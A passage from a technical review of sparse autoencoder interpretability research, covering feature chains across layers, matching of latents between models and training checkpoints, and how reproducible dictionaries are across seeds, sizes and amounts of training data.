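Kaneko and colleagues built chains in GPT-2 Large by following each latent's strongest counterparts. The praise latent keeps a clear successor at all three hops, with top-1 masses of about 0.3. Other latents behave differently:

- **Splitting:** A latent for speech leads to one for what someone said, with a mass of 0.22, and one for who said it, with 0.18.
- **Merging:** Two latents for attribution lead to the same successor, with masses of 0.19 and 0.21.
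- **Fading:** A latent for local syntax has a top-1 mass of 0.17 at first, but this falls to 0.07 as its coupling spreads over more latents.

They also followed 20 chains from fixed starting latents and averaged the top-1 mass at each hop:

| Hop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The links are more concentrated at every hop and weaken only slowly, but at each step about three quarters of a latent's coupling still goes to latents outside the chain. No single cutoff works for every method, because the averages differ. The syntax latent's first mass of 0.17, for example, is weak for sparse-to-sparse learning but average for an end-to-end SAE.

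Concentrated links also force many chains to merge. GPT-2 Large's dictionaries have 20,480 latents each, but the coupling between them passes through a residual stream of only $d = 1{,}280$ dimensions. Suppose every latent has a top-1 mass of $p$, and $n$ different latents serve as strongest counterparts. Take one source latent for each counterpart, scale its couplings so that the strongest is 1, and arrange them in an $n \times n$ table with the strongest ones on the diagonal. The diagonal then adds up to $n$. No entry is larger than 1 in absolute value, and the absolute values in a column add up to at most $1/p$, so their squares do too. Because the table has rank at most $d$, the square of its diagonal sum is at most $d$ times the sum of all its squared entries:

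$$n^2 \le d \cdot \frac{n}{p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \le \frac{d}{p}$$

For $p = 0.28$, this allows at most 4,571 different counterparts, or 22% of the dictionary. If the 20 chains were typical, at least four or five latents would share each counterpart on average. One-to-one chains with links this strong can't cover the whole dictionary.

### Why concentrated weights prove little

Top-1 mass measures how concentrated each latent's weights are, not whether they fall on the right counterpart. A random permutation would give every latent a top-1 mass of 1, because it puts all of a latent's weight on a single counterpart, but it would not help predict which latents fire.

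The same thing happens in trained maps, as Kaneko and colleagues' two controls show: the unchanged residual stream and the unconstrained linear map from one code to the next. With the output measure added, the averages over the eight models are:

| Method | Top-five share | $R^2$ | Output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged residual stream | Undefined | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Unconstrained map | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
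| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

Kaneko and colleagues explain that the unconstrained map can have such concentrated weights and still predict poorly because it performs the whole conversion between the two codes, so the dictionaries don't have to line up. Having to predict an actual residual vector prevents this. The 0.587 should be compared with the unchanged stream's 0.323, not zero.

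Another control continued training from the same pretrained transcoders for the same number of steps, but still predicted the next residual vector instead of the next code. In GPT-2 Large, it reached a top-five share of only 0.314 and an $R^2$ of 0.374, so the improvement comes from the sparse target, not the extra training.

The two correspondence measures are not independent evidence that the chains are right, because training directly rewards an earlier code for predicting the next one. Higher predictability and more concentrated coupling mainly show that training succeeded. Dictionaries that represent predictable features well but miss those that the model creates or discards could produce the same scores. $R^2$ also uses all latents at once, so it can be high even if many individual links are wrong. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the measures overlap with the training objective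 and treat steering and ablation as their main independent evidence.

The steering tests strengthened or weakened latents associated with positive sentiment or truthful answers. At matched changes in the output probabilities, sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 Large, removing the most active latents from sparse-to-sparse learning changed the output 1.52 times as much as removing other latents with matched activations, compared with 1.37 times for the end-to-end SAE. These results suggest that the latents affect the model's output, but they don't test individual links, because the steering changes latents at every layer and the ablations measure the effect on the output, not on the next latent in a chain.

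## Can a chain run from one model to another, or through training?

Two separate models don't share a coordinate system, so researchers link their latents by comparing responses to the same inputs or by training one dictionary for both models. Both approaches find many shared features. Studies of separate models haven't followed a latent from one model to a second and then to a third, so the longer chains come from checkpoints of a single training run.

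### What replaces the weights

Comparing decoder directions by cosine fails even for two models of the same width. Apart from details of the normalisation, rotating a model's whole residual stream and adjusting every weight matrix to match leaves its predictions unchanged. Training therefore does little to make two models use the same coordinates. *SharedSAE* matched each entry of one model's residual stream to the most correlated entry of another's, and the median correlation was only 0.14.

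Comparing activations on shared text avoids the problem, but the models may split that text into different tokens. One model may treat "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduced a way to align the tokens of two models, which *SharedSAE* extends to four. The method goes through all the token sequences together. Where they differ, it adds tokens to whichever stretch covers the least text until all the stretches cover the same characters. It then compares the activations at the last token of each stretch, where each model has processed the whole stretch.

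For four models with different tokenizers, 93% of the stretches of text were a single token in every model. Of about 11,500 chunks of English web text, only nine failed to align fully, mostly because of words in Khmer and other non-Latin scripts. Alignment could be much harder for text in those scripts.

### Do matched latents have the same geometry?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether two models arrange their features in the same way, allowing for rotation. They chose models with the same tokenizer so that they didn't have to align tokens. They matched each latent in one model to the most correlated latent in the other, then dropped pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs where several latents had the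 same match. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

They then put the decoder directions of the remaining latents into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with row $i$ of each belonging to pair $i$, and compared the matrices in two ways:

- **Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA)** first discards the directions in which the rows vary least. It then looks for a vector $a$ in one space and $b$ in the other that make $Xa$ and $Yb$ as correlated as possible, repeats this for further directions, and averages the correlations.
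- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distances between all latents within each model, $\|x_i - x_j\|$ and $\|y_i - y_j\|$, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. The RSA scores may be much lower because RSA compares the distances within each space directly, whereas SVCCA can stretch and skew one space to fit the other.

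*Semantic Convergence* repeated the comparison on the same two models and found a peak SVCCA score of 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger. Random pairings scored between 0.005 and 0.034. Both studies found the best agreement in the middle layers. In *Semantic Convergence*, early layers scored about 0.35, and the last layer tested in the larger model averaged 0.37. Lan and colleagues found the same pattern in two Pythia models, but the first layer of every model failed their significance test.

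Individual latents in two models can match well even when the models don't share a geometry. In *Semantic Convergence*, the average correlation between matched latents was highest for layers 22 and 39, at 0.70, although layer 39 had poor SVCCA scores. Two latents can both respond to the same word even if their positions relative to other latents differ between the models.

The scores are also weak evidence of how much of each dictionary the models share. A score of 0.70 describes only the fifth of the pairs that passed the filters, and the random baseline uses the same selected latents. Another weakness is that Lan and colleagues used only 22,500 tokens for Gemma, so a latent that fires once in a thousand tokens would fire about 22 times. By comparison, Balcells and colleagues used 10 million tokens to match latents within GPT-2 small.

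### Models with different architectures

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Both models had the same training text and tokenizer. For each Pythia latent, the researchers searched all 24 layers of Mamba for the most correlated latent over 1 million tokens.

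The best correlation between each Pythia latent and any Mamba latent averaged 0.68. A random dictionary with the same number of latents and the same sparsity stayed below 0.20, so searching many candidates alone doesn't explain the result. Matching with a second Pythia model trained from another seed gave 0.73, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. More than a quarter of the Pythia latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Individual neurons matched much less well, averaging 0.29.

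Matched latents also tended to be at the same relative depth. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, and the best match for a latent in layer $l$ of Pythia was usually near layer $2l$ of Mamba. Relative depth is therefore a natural way to choose the layer at each hop of a chain between models.

The agreement is weaker for less closely related models. *SharedSAE* trained separate SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B and matched each latent to its most correlated counterpart in another model. The median correlation was about 0.43. These models have different developers, tokenizers and training data, and the search covered only one layer of each, so it isn't clear which of these factors matters most.

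While inspecting pairs of latents, Wang and colleagues noticed that a higher correlation did not always mean a closer match in meaning, because complex features are harder to match than simple ones. For example, a latent for the phrase "more or less" has an obvious counterpart, while one for titles of intellectual works may overlap with several.

### One dictionary for several models

Training a shared dictionary makes the links part of the design. In a universal SAE, from Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same list of latents. Each training step picks one model $i$ at random, encodes its activity $A^{(i)}$ with its encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$, and uses the resulting code to reconstruct every model's activity:

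$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\| A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\!\left(A^{(i)}\right) D^{(j)} \right\|$$

Here $M$ is the number of models and $D^{(j)}$ is model $j$'s decoder. A latent for dogs' faces therefore has to help reconstruct every model's activations, whichever model the code came from.

A universal SAE with 6,144 latents was trained on three image models (DINOv2, SigLIP and a Vision Transformer trained to classify images). The SAE's code for any one model's activations explained some of the variance in the other models' activations. The entropy of each latent's firings measured how evenly they were spread across the three models, scaled so that 1 means an even spread. More than 1,000 latents were close to 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6. A latent that fires equally in two models and never in the third would have an entropy of $\log 2/\log 3 \approx 0.63$, so many in the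 second group probably belong mainly to two models.

Latents that are spread evenly across models can still fire on different images. When a latent fired in DINOv2, it fired in all three models 27% of the time. The figure was 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For about the 100 most important latents, the range was 50% to 80%. More important latents tended to fire in all three models more often, but this is partly by construction, because importance is measured using a latent's average activation, which rises when it fires more often.

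The shared dictionary also contained latents that separate SAEs did not. Only 23% to 38% of its decoder directions, depending on the model, had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their matched directions in an SAE trained on that model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that joint training uncovers features that separate training misses. It could also mean that training one dictionary to reconstruct several models' activations distorts the features of each model.

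Some latents fired almost only in DINOv2. They responded to perspective, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, and to tilted scenes. DINOv2 learns partly by comparing different views of one image, so it could plausibly learn geometric features.

### Does a shared index mean a shared feature?

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) objects that such methods align concepts only by index, since each model keeps its own encoder and decoder. Latent 512, for example, could respond to different things in different models.

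*SharedSAE* tested this on its four language models, comparing its shared dictionary with a universal SAE and with SPARC, which selects one set of active latents for all models. The table gives the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models, first when active latents are selected jointly and then when they are selected separately for each model.

| Method | Joint choice | Separate choice |
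|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal SAE | Not applicable | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Not applicable | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |

SPARC scored high under joint choice largely because it forced the models to activate the same latents. With the universal SAE, the models agreed on the most frequent latents but not on the typical one. In half of its training steps, SharedSAE chooses latents using a single random model, which prepares it for use on each model separately. In the joint steps, it scales the models' contributions so that a model with large activations can't dominate the choice.

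Even then, only about 59 of the 128 latents selected for a token were the same in all four models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) first translates each model's activity into a common space and then trains one ordinary SAE there. Any two of its models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, which is an overlap of about 0.6 when shared latents are divided by all latents active in either model. The overlap was the same for OLMo, although the SAE was not trained on its activity.

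Models can also use a shared feature differently. In *SharedSAE*, scores for how well a latent's description matches its activations correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for its effect on the output correlated at only 0.48. A link between models is therefore better evidence that both detect praise, for example, than that both use it in the same way.

### Comparing a model with its fine-tuned version

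Fine-tuning turns a base model into a chat model by training it further. Researchers can look for the features this adds by using a crosscoder with one decoder per model instead of one per layer. If a latent's decoder vector has length zero in the base model and a substantial length in the chat model, that suggests fine-tuning created the feature.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that it is often wrong to conclude that a feature belongs only to the chat model. It describes two ways the usual sparsity penalty makes a shared feature look exclusive to that model.

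The first is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty pushes a useful decoder all the way to zero. Suppose a latent has activation $f$, and the feature's true length in one of the models is $b$. With a decoder of length $d$ in the right direction, that model adds

$$f^2(b-d)^2 + \lambda f d$$

to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best length is $b - \lambda/(2f)$, or zero if that is negative. For $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature of length 1 in the chat model gets a decoder of length 0.75. If the same feature has length 0.2 in the base model, its decoder there vanishes, and the feature seems to be new when fine-tuning only made it stronger.

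The second is *latent decoupling*. The crosscoder represents a feature with one latent in the chat model and with other latents in the base model. In the simplest case, each model has one exclusive latent for the feature, and the two latents point in the same direction. The penalty does not prevent this, because it is the same as for a single shared latent. The penalty on a shared latent is its activation times the sum of its two decoder lengths, which equals the total penalty on two exclusive latents with the same activation.

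To detect these errors, the study checks whether the base model contains the contribution of a supposedly chat-only latent. If the contribution is in the part of the base model's activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the latent has probably shrunk. If it is in the part that other latents reconstructed, the feature has probably decoupled. By this test, most of the standard crosscoder's supposedly chat-only latents were not specific to the chat model.

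Most of the apparently exclusive latents were specific to one model in a BatchTopK crosscoder, which replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents across a batch of tokens. Training then has no penalty on long decoders that would shrink them. The limit also discourages decoupling, because two exclusive latents use twice as much of it as one shared latent.

### Lineages through training

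Stecher and colleagues built chains through training, using seven checkpoints of each of two Pythia models. They trained a new SAE for each of four layers at every checkpoint, then matched latents one to one between successive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens. A lineage is the longest unbroken run of matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. It begins with a birth, when an active latent has no acceptable predecessor.

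The number of feature births per training step fell about fortyfold within roughly the first 1% of training, then another tenfold over the rest. Part of this drop may come from the spacing of the checkpoints. The first interval covers 1,000 steps and some later ones cover 40,000, so a feature that appears and vanishes between two late checkpoints isn't counted.

What best predicted survival was how broadly a latent fired after 1,000 steps. Stecher and colleagues ranked the latents active at that point by firing entropy, a measure of this breadth, and followed them to the end of training at step 143,000. They also picked out persistent lineages, those stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start:

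| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the broadest quarter | 43% | 38% |
| Survival of the narrowest quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Persistent lineages | 51 | 49 |
| Persistent lineages present by step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |

About a third of the persistent lineages had weakly active precursors before training began, when the weights were still random.

The definition of an active latent probably exaggerates how much breadth helps a latent survive. A latent counts as active only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the tokens. A narrow latent just above this cutoff can be counted as dead after firing slightly less often, while a broad one can decline much further before it falls below the cutoff. At the end of training, only 2,408 of the about 197,000 latents in Pythia-160M's four dictionaries were active. The lineages describe this small set of frequent latents, and rare features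 may have quite different histories.

A classifier that used six properties of a latent's firing at step 1,000 ranked future persistent latents above other latents about 80% of the time. Identifying individual persistent latents was much harder because they are so rare. In Pythia-160M, only 4 of the classifier's 37 top candidates persisted, though this was still nine times the rate expected by chance.

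Persistent latents also seem to affect the model's predictions more. Removing all of them together from Pythia-160M raised the prediction loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of less persistent latents at the same layers raised it by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. In the smaller model, nearly all the effect came from 19 latents with no clear meaning, many of which respond to fragments of characters and separators. Removing the other 32, which have clearer descriptions, raised the loss by only 0.001.

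A lineage tracks when a latent fires, but the latent's decoder direction can change completely during training. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the decoder directions of the persistent latents in the finished Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as it does when those latents are removed.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* distinguishes several ways further training can change a feature. Its direction can rotate, its length can shrink, or later layers can stop reading it correctly. A chain based on activations can follow a feature through a rotation. But if only the later layers change, the feature fires and writes the same vector as before, so neither activations nor directions would show that the model no longer uses it properly.

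### Change in the model or in the SAE?

Training a new SAE at each checkpoint can break a lineage even if the model hasn't changed, because two SAEs trained on the same activations learn somewhat different latents. Suppose retraining alone loses 10% of the matches at each step. After the five steps from checkpoint 1,000 to the end, only 59% of the lineages would remain even if the model had stopped learning. If 43% were observed to survive, the true survival rate would be about 73% (0.43 / 0.59).

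Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis from other starting points, and the number of persistent lineages varied by at most 12%. This suggests that the number is fairly stable, but two runs with the same number of persistent lineages could still contain different ones.

They also describe a case in which the model itself clearly changed. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active latents in layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, leaving the layer with no persistent lineages. Over the same period, the residual stream's activity, measured without an SAE, narrowed from the equivalent of 84 dimensions to 28. Training the final SAE ten times longer produced 38 active latents instead of 37. But the SAE for this layer had become so poor that replacing the layer with its average did less damage than replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction. The features may therefore have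 survived in a form that the SAE could no longer describe.

Researchers can instead start each SAE from the weights of the previous one, so that latents keep their index, or train one crosscoder on several checkpoints. Either method would avoid accidental breaks in the chain but could make features look more continuous than they are. For example, an SAE that starts with a praise latent may keep it only because replacing it would barely lower the training loss.

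Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, combine a fixed SAE with retrained ones. They start from a latent at one layer and one moment of training and look for it at every other layer and moment in two ways. They apply the original SAE there and compute the rank correlation between the latent's old and new activations. They also look for the most correlated latent in an SAE trained at that layer and moment. The score is the higher of the two correlations.

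Using both methods helps because the fixed SAE misses a feature whose direction has rotated, while a retrained SAE may fail to rediscover a feature that is still there. Taking the higher of the two scores makes it less likely that a feature will wrongly seem to have disappeared, but it makes false matches more likely, especially since the retrained SAE's score is already the best of many candidates. The method also ignores similarities below half of the latent's best score elsewhere. Because this cutoff is relative, a latent that never scores above 0.2 can still appear to have a history.

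Järve and colleagues found that features often move between layers during training, mostly early on and more often to earlier layers than to later ones. Features in deeper layers became stable sooner, and the size of the training set made little difference to most of the measures.

If language models behave in the same way, some of the features recorded as dying in the Pythia study may have moved to another layer. A chain that stays in one layer ends when its feature moves, and the feature is then counted as new in the other layer.

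### A chain through three separate models

To follow a praise feature from Gemma 1 2B to Gemma 2 2B and then to Gemma 2 9B, we would have to run all three models on the same text with aligned tokens. The second link would have to start at the same layer and latent where the first one ended, even if another layer of the middle model matched the third model better. Each link would also need a correlation high enough for us to infer something about the two ends of the chain.

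Pearson correlation is a cosine computed after subtracting the means, so the lower bound on composed cosines applies to it too. Two links of 0.95 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.80 between the ends. Two links of 0.68, the average for links between Pythia and Mamba, don't guarantee a positive correlation, because the bound is slightly below zero. Two links of 0.5, the threshold for lineages, don't guarantee one either, although the persistent Pythia latents resemble their final versions when compared directly.

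Low coverage may be just as serious a problem. If 20% of latents pass Lan and colleagues' filters at each hop, independently of the other hops, only 4% have a complete chain through three models. The share stays at 20% if the same widely shared latents pass every time.

The studies of separately trained language models described here don't report such a test for SAE latents. Lan and colleagues linked Gemma 1 2B to Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, which provides much of what the test needs, but they analysed each pair separately. *SharedSAE* notes that matching separate dictionaries in pairs doesn't extend to four models, because it doesn't produce latents that all four share. The nearest test is by Horoi and colleagues on neurons of image classifiers, where matching through a third network changed the partners of at least half the neurons on average.

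A shared dictionary removes the need to chain matches between models. Every model links to the same central list, so matching two models directly gives the same result as matching them through a third. One can still check whether the latents respond alike in different models. For frequently active latents in *SharedSAE*, typically 37 of the 50 places in the text where a latent was most active were the same in any two models, and 26 were the same in all four. Separate SAEs matched in pairs shared only 15.

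## Would a second set of dictionaries give the same chains?

A second set of dictionaries would probably reproduce some chains and break others. An SAE's latents depend on its random seed, its size and its training data as well as on the model. If a praise latent at layer 14 has no close counterpart at layer 15, the model may have stopped representing the feature, or the SAE for layer 15 may not have learned it. Training a second SAE on the same layer shows how often SAEs miss features in this way, because any disagreement between two SAEs trained on the same layer must come from the SAEs and not the model.

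### SAEs that differ only in their seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same text in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B.

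Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents slowly, and with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well. The latent matched with it in a second SAE had a cosine of about 0.1 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A chain that passes through the citation latent could not be rebuilt from the second SAE.

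Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than 42% partly because the test ignores the encoders, but the model, location and dictionary size also differ.

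The average hides a split. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The shares depend on the type of SAE:

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
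| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE, which penalises the sum of the activations, is the most reproducible but reconstructs worst. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones, and less overlap in larger dictionaries. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

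Stability also depends on depth. In GPT-2 small, the unstable share of a TopK dictionary fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Less reproducible dictionaries may therefore explain some of the poor matching that other researchers found between early layers. The pattern isn't universal, though. With 65,536 latents, 47% of the dictionary at layer 7 of Pythia-160M was unstable.

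The most direct result for chains comes from neighbouring layers of GPT-2, where stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a counterpart in the next layer with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. Stable latents may represent features that persist across more layers, or the next layer's SAE may be more likely to learn them. Either way, a missing link is weak evidence about the model if a second SAE at the same layer would also lack the latent where the link starts.

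### Size and training data

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a large enough dictionary would give a canonical list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that don't break down further. They compared SAEs of different sizes by adding latents from a larger one to a smaller one. A latent that improves the reconstruction supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsens it adds a second copy of information the smaller SAE already represented.

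On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, 657 latents in an SAE with 1,536 latents had no close match in an SAE with 768. One of them responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest latents in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger. A chain of "make sure" latents would therefore end at the smaller SAE even if the model still represented the phrase.

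Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they may combine features instead of separating them. A small SAE might use one latent for blue and another for squares, while a large one has a single latent for blue squares. This makes the description sparser without adding information. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German.

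The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so many latents may not be simple combinations of its parts. But those parts resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the right units and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. A chain can therefore follow "scientist" in one set of dictionaries and "Einstein" in another without either being wrong.

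More training data makes latents more reproducible, but slowly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens, all at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the share of latents that met the standard used in Paulo and Belrose's test.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
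| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million, so good reconstruction doesn't imply that an SAE has settled on its latents. The percentages may even be higher than a new seed would give. In two of the three matched pairs the paper describes, the latents have the same index in both SAEs (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other), which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights.

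Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries with different seeds on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising, but ever more slowly. More data alone probably won't make every latent reproducible.

Shared starting weights may also have affected the best-known results on chains. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. SAE Match and most of the flow graphs for Gemma 2 2B use these SAEs. If several dictionaries would reconstruct a layer about equally well, starting from the same weights could lead neighbouring SAEs to settle on the same one. Paulo and Belrose think that SAE Match's good results probably depend on the shared seed. The seed can't have kept all the latents in the same order, since Balagansky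 and colleagues found large errors when they compared the SAEs entry by entry. Measuring its effect would require Gemma SAEs trained from different seeds.

### Removing a latent and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether matched latents are interchangeable in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each setting, the study trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. It matched every sampled latent by decoder cosine to a partner in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs. It then removed the latent and, separately, its partner, and compared the two changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

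$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a partner just passes if removing it has an effect in the same direction but half as large.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

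Shuffling the partners among the sampled latents left no passing pairs, so the matching does find real counterparts. The rise from layer 6 to layer 11 of DINOv2 is harder to interpret. Small differences have less room to grow after layer 11, because a change there passes through only one more layer before the output, while a change at layer 6 passes through six. The SAEs at layer 6 also used 552 latents per image patch, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11. All the SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, so more data might raise every figure.

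A high decoder cosine was necessary but not sufficient for a pass. In the three settings used for the main test, which exclude the larger SAEs at layer 11 of DINOv2, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs that met this condition still failed. Cutoffs of 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder predicted the result correctly for all but 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

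The reason for such a strict decoder cutoff is visible in the error at the layer itself, before later layers change anything. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the co-activation, and $r$ the partner's overall activation strength divided by the first latent's, this error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is lowest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - c^2\rho^2$. An error of 0.25 or less therefore requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, so they fail even if they always fire together. A pair also fails if its cosine and co-activation are both 0.9. A link at the usual cutoff of 0.7 is evidence that two latents are related, but not that they are interchangeable.

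Predicting the outcome from the error at the layer gave only 23 to 34 wrong predictions per setting, and it took about a hundredth of the extra time that the full test took at layer 6. It can't completely replace the full test, because one pair kept passing at the layer and failing at the output, even on a new set of images.

The same latents tend to pass every time. In the smaller SAEs at layer 11, 368 of the 640 sampled latents passed with their partners in all four other SAEs. If each pair had passed independently with a probability of 70%, we would expect only about 153. A chain of reproducible latents is therefore much more likely to survive a change of dictionaries than we would predict from the average pass rate.

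### Rare latents and shared subspaces

Latents that contribute little to the reconstruction account for a disproportionate share of the disagreement between seeds. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs from five seeds on four language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two small models trained on children's stories. They used their transport plan to divide the total disagreement among the latents. In the three larger models, the strongest latents, which held half of the activation energy, accounted for 16% to 29% of the disagreement, while the weakest, which held a tenth, accounted for 28% to 40%.

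These shares are more informative than the total, which depends on how much the plan is smoothed. Agreement also varied with the text in the smallest model, where SAEs disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The other three models showed no clear difference between the topics, with ten seeds per model.

The results for GPT-2 are similar. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Descriptions of unstable latents mention a substring 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also harms the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. Chains for broad features such as praise may therefore be more reliable than chains for fragments such as words that begin with "Tro". Rare but important features could be among the hardest to follow.

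Unstable latents can still reflect real structure, however. When several features have directions that lie in one plane, many different sets of latents can describe that plane about equally well, so SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different sets. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. A latent for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, but the plane itself was more consistent across SAEs than chance would predict.

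They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for most of the variation among another SAE's unstable latents. This suggests linking groups of latents, or the subspaces they span, instead of single latents. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also argues for subspaces. In image models, a rabbit feature can take up a few dimensions, with the ears in one part and the face in another.

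The subspace in GPT-2 is far larger than that. Its effective size is about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable latents. Linking subspaces of that size would reveal almost nothing about any particular feature. A subspace would need to be small and have a recognisable meaning to be useful in a chain.

Using groups of latents also fixed few of the failed matches in the image models. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* replaced each latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE, fitted to reproduce that latent's contribution. In the smaller SAEs at layer 11, this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. Evidently, two SAEs can span similar directions even when no combination of latents in one reproduces when and how strongly a latent in the other fires.

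### Training for consistency

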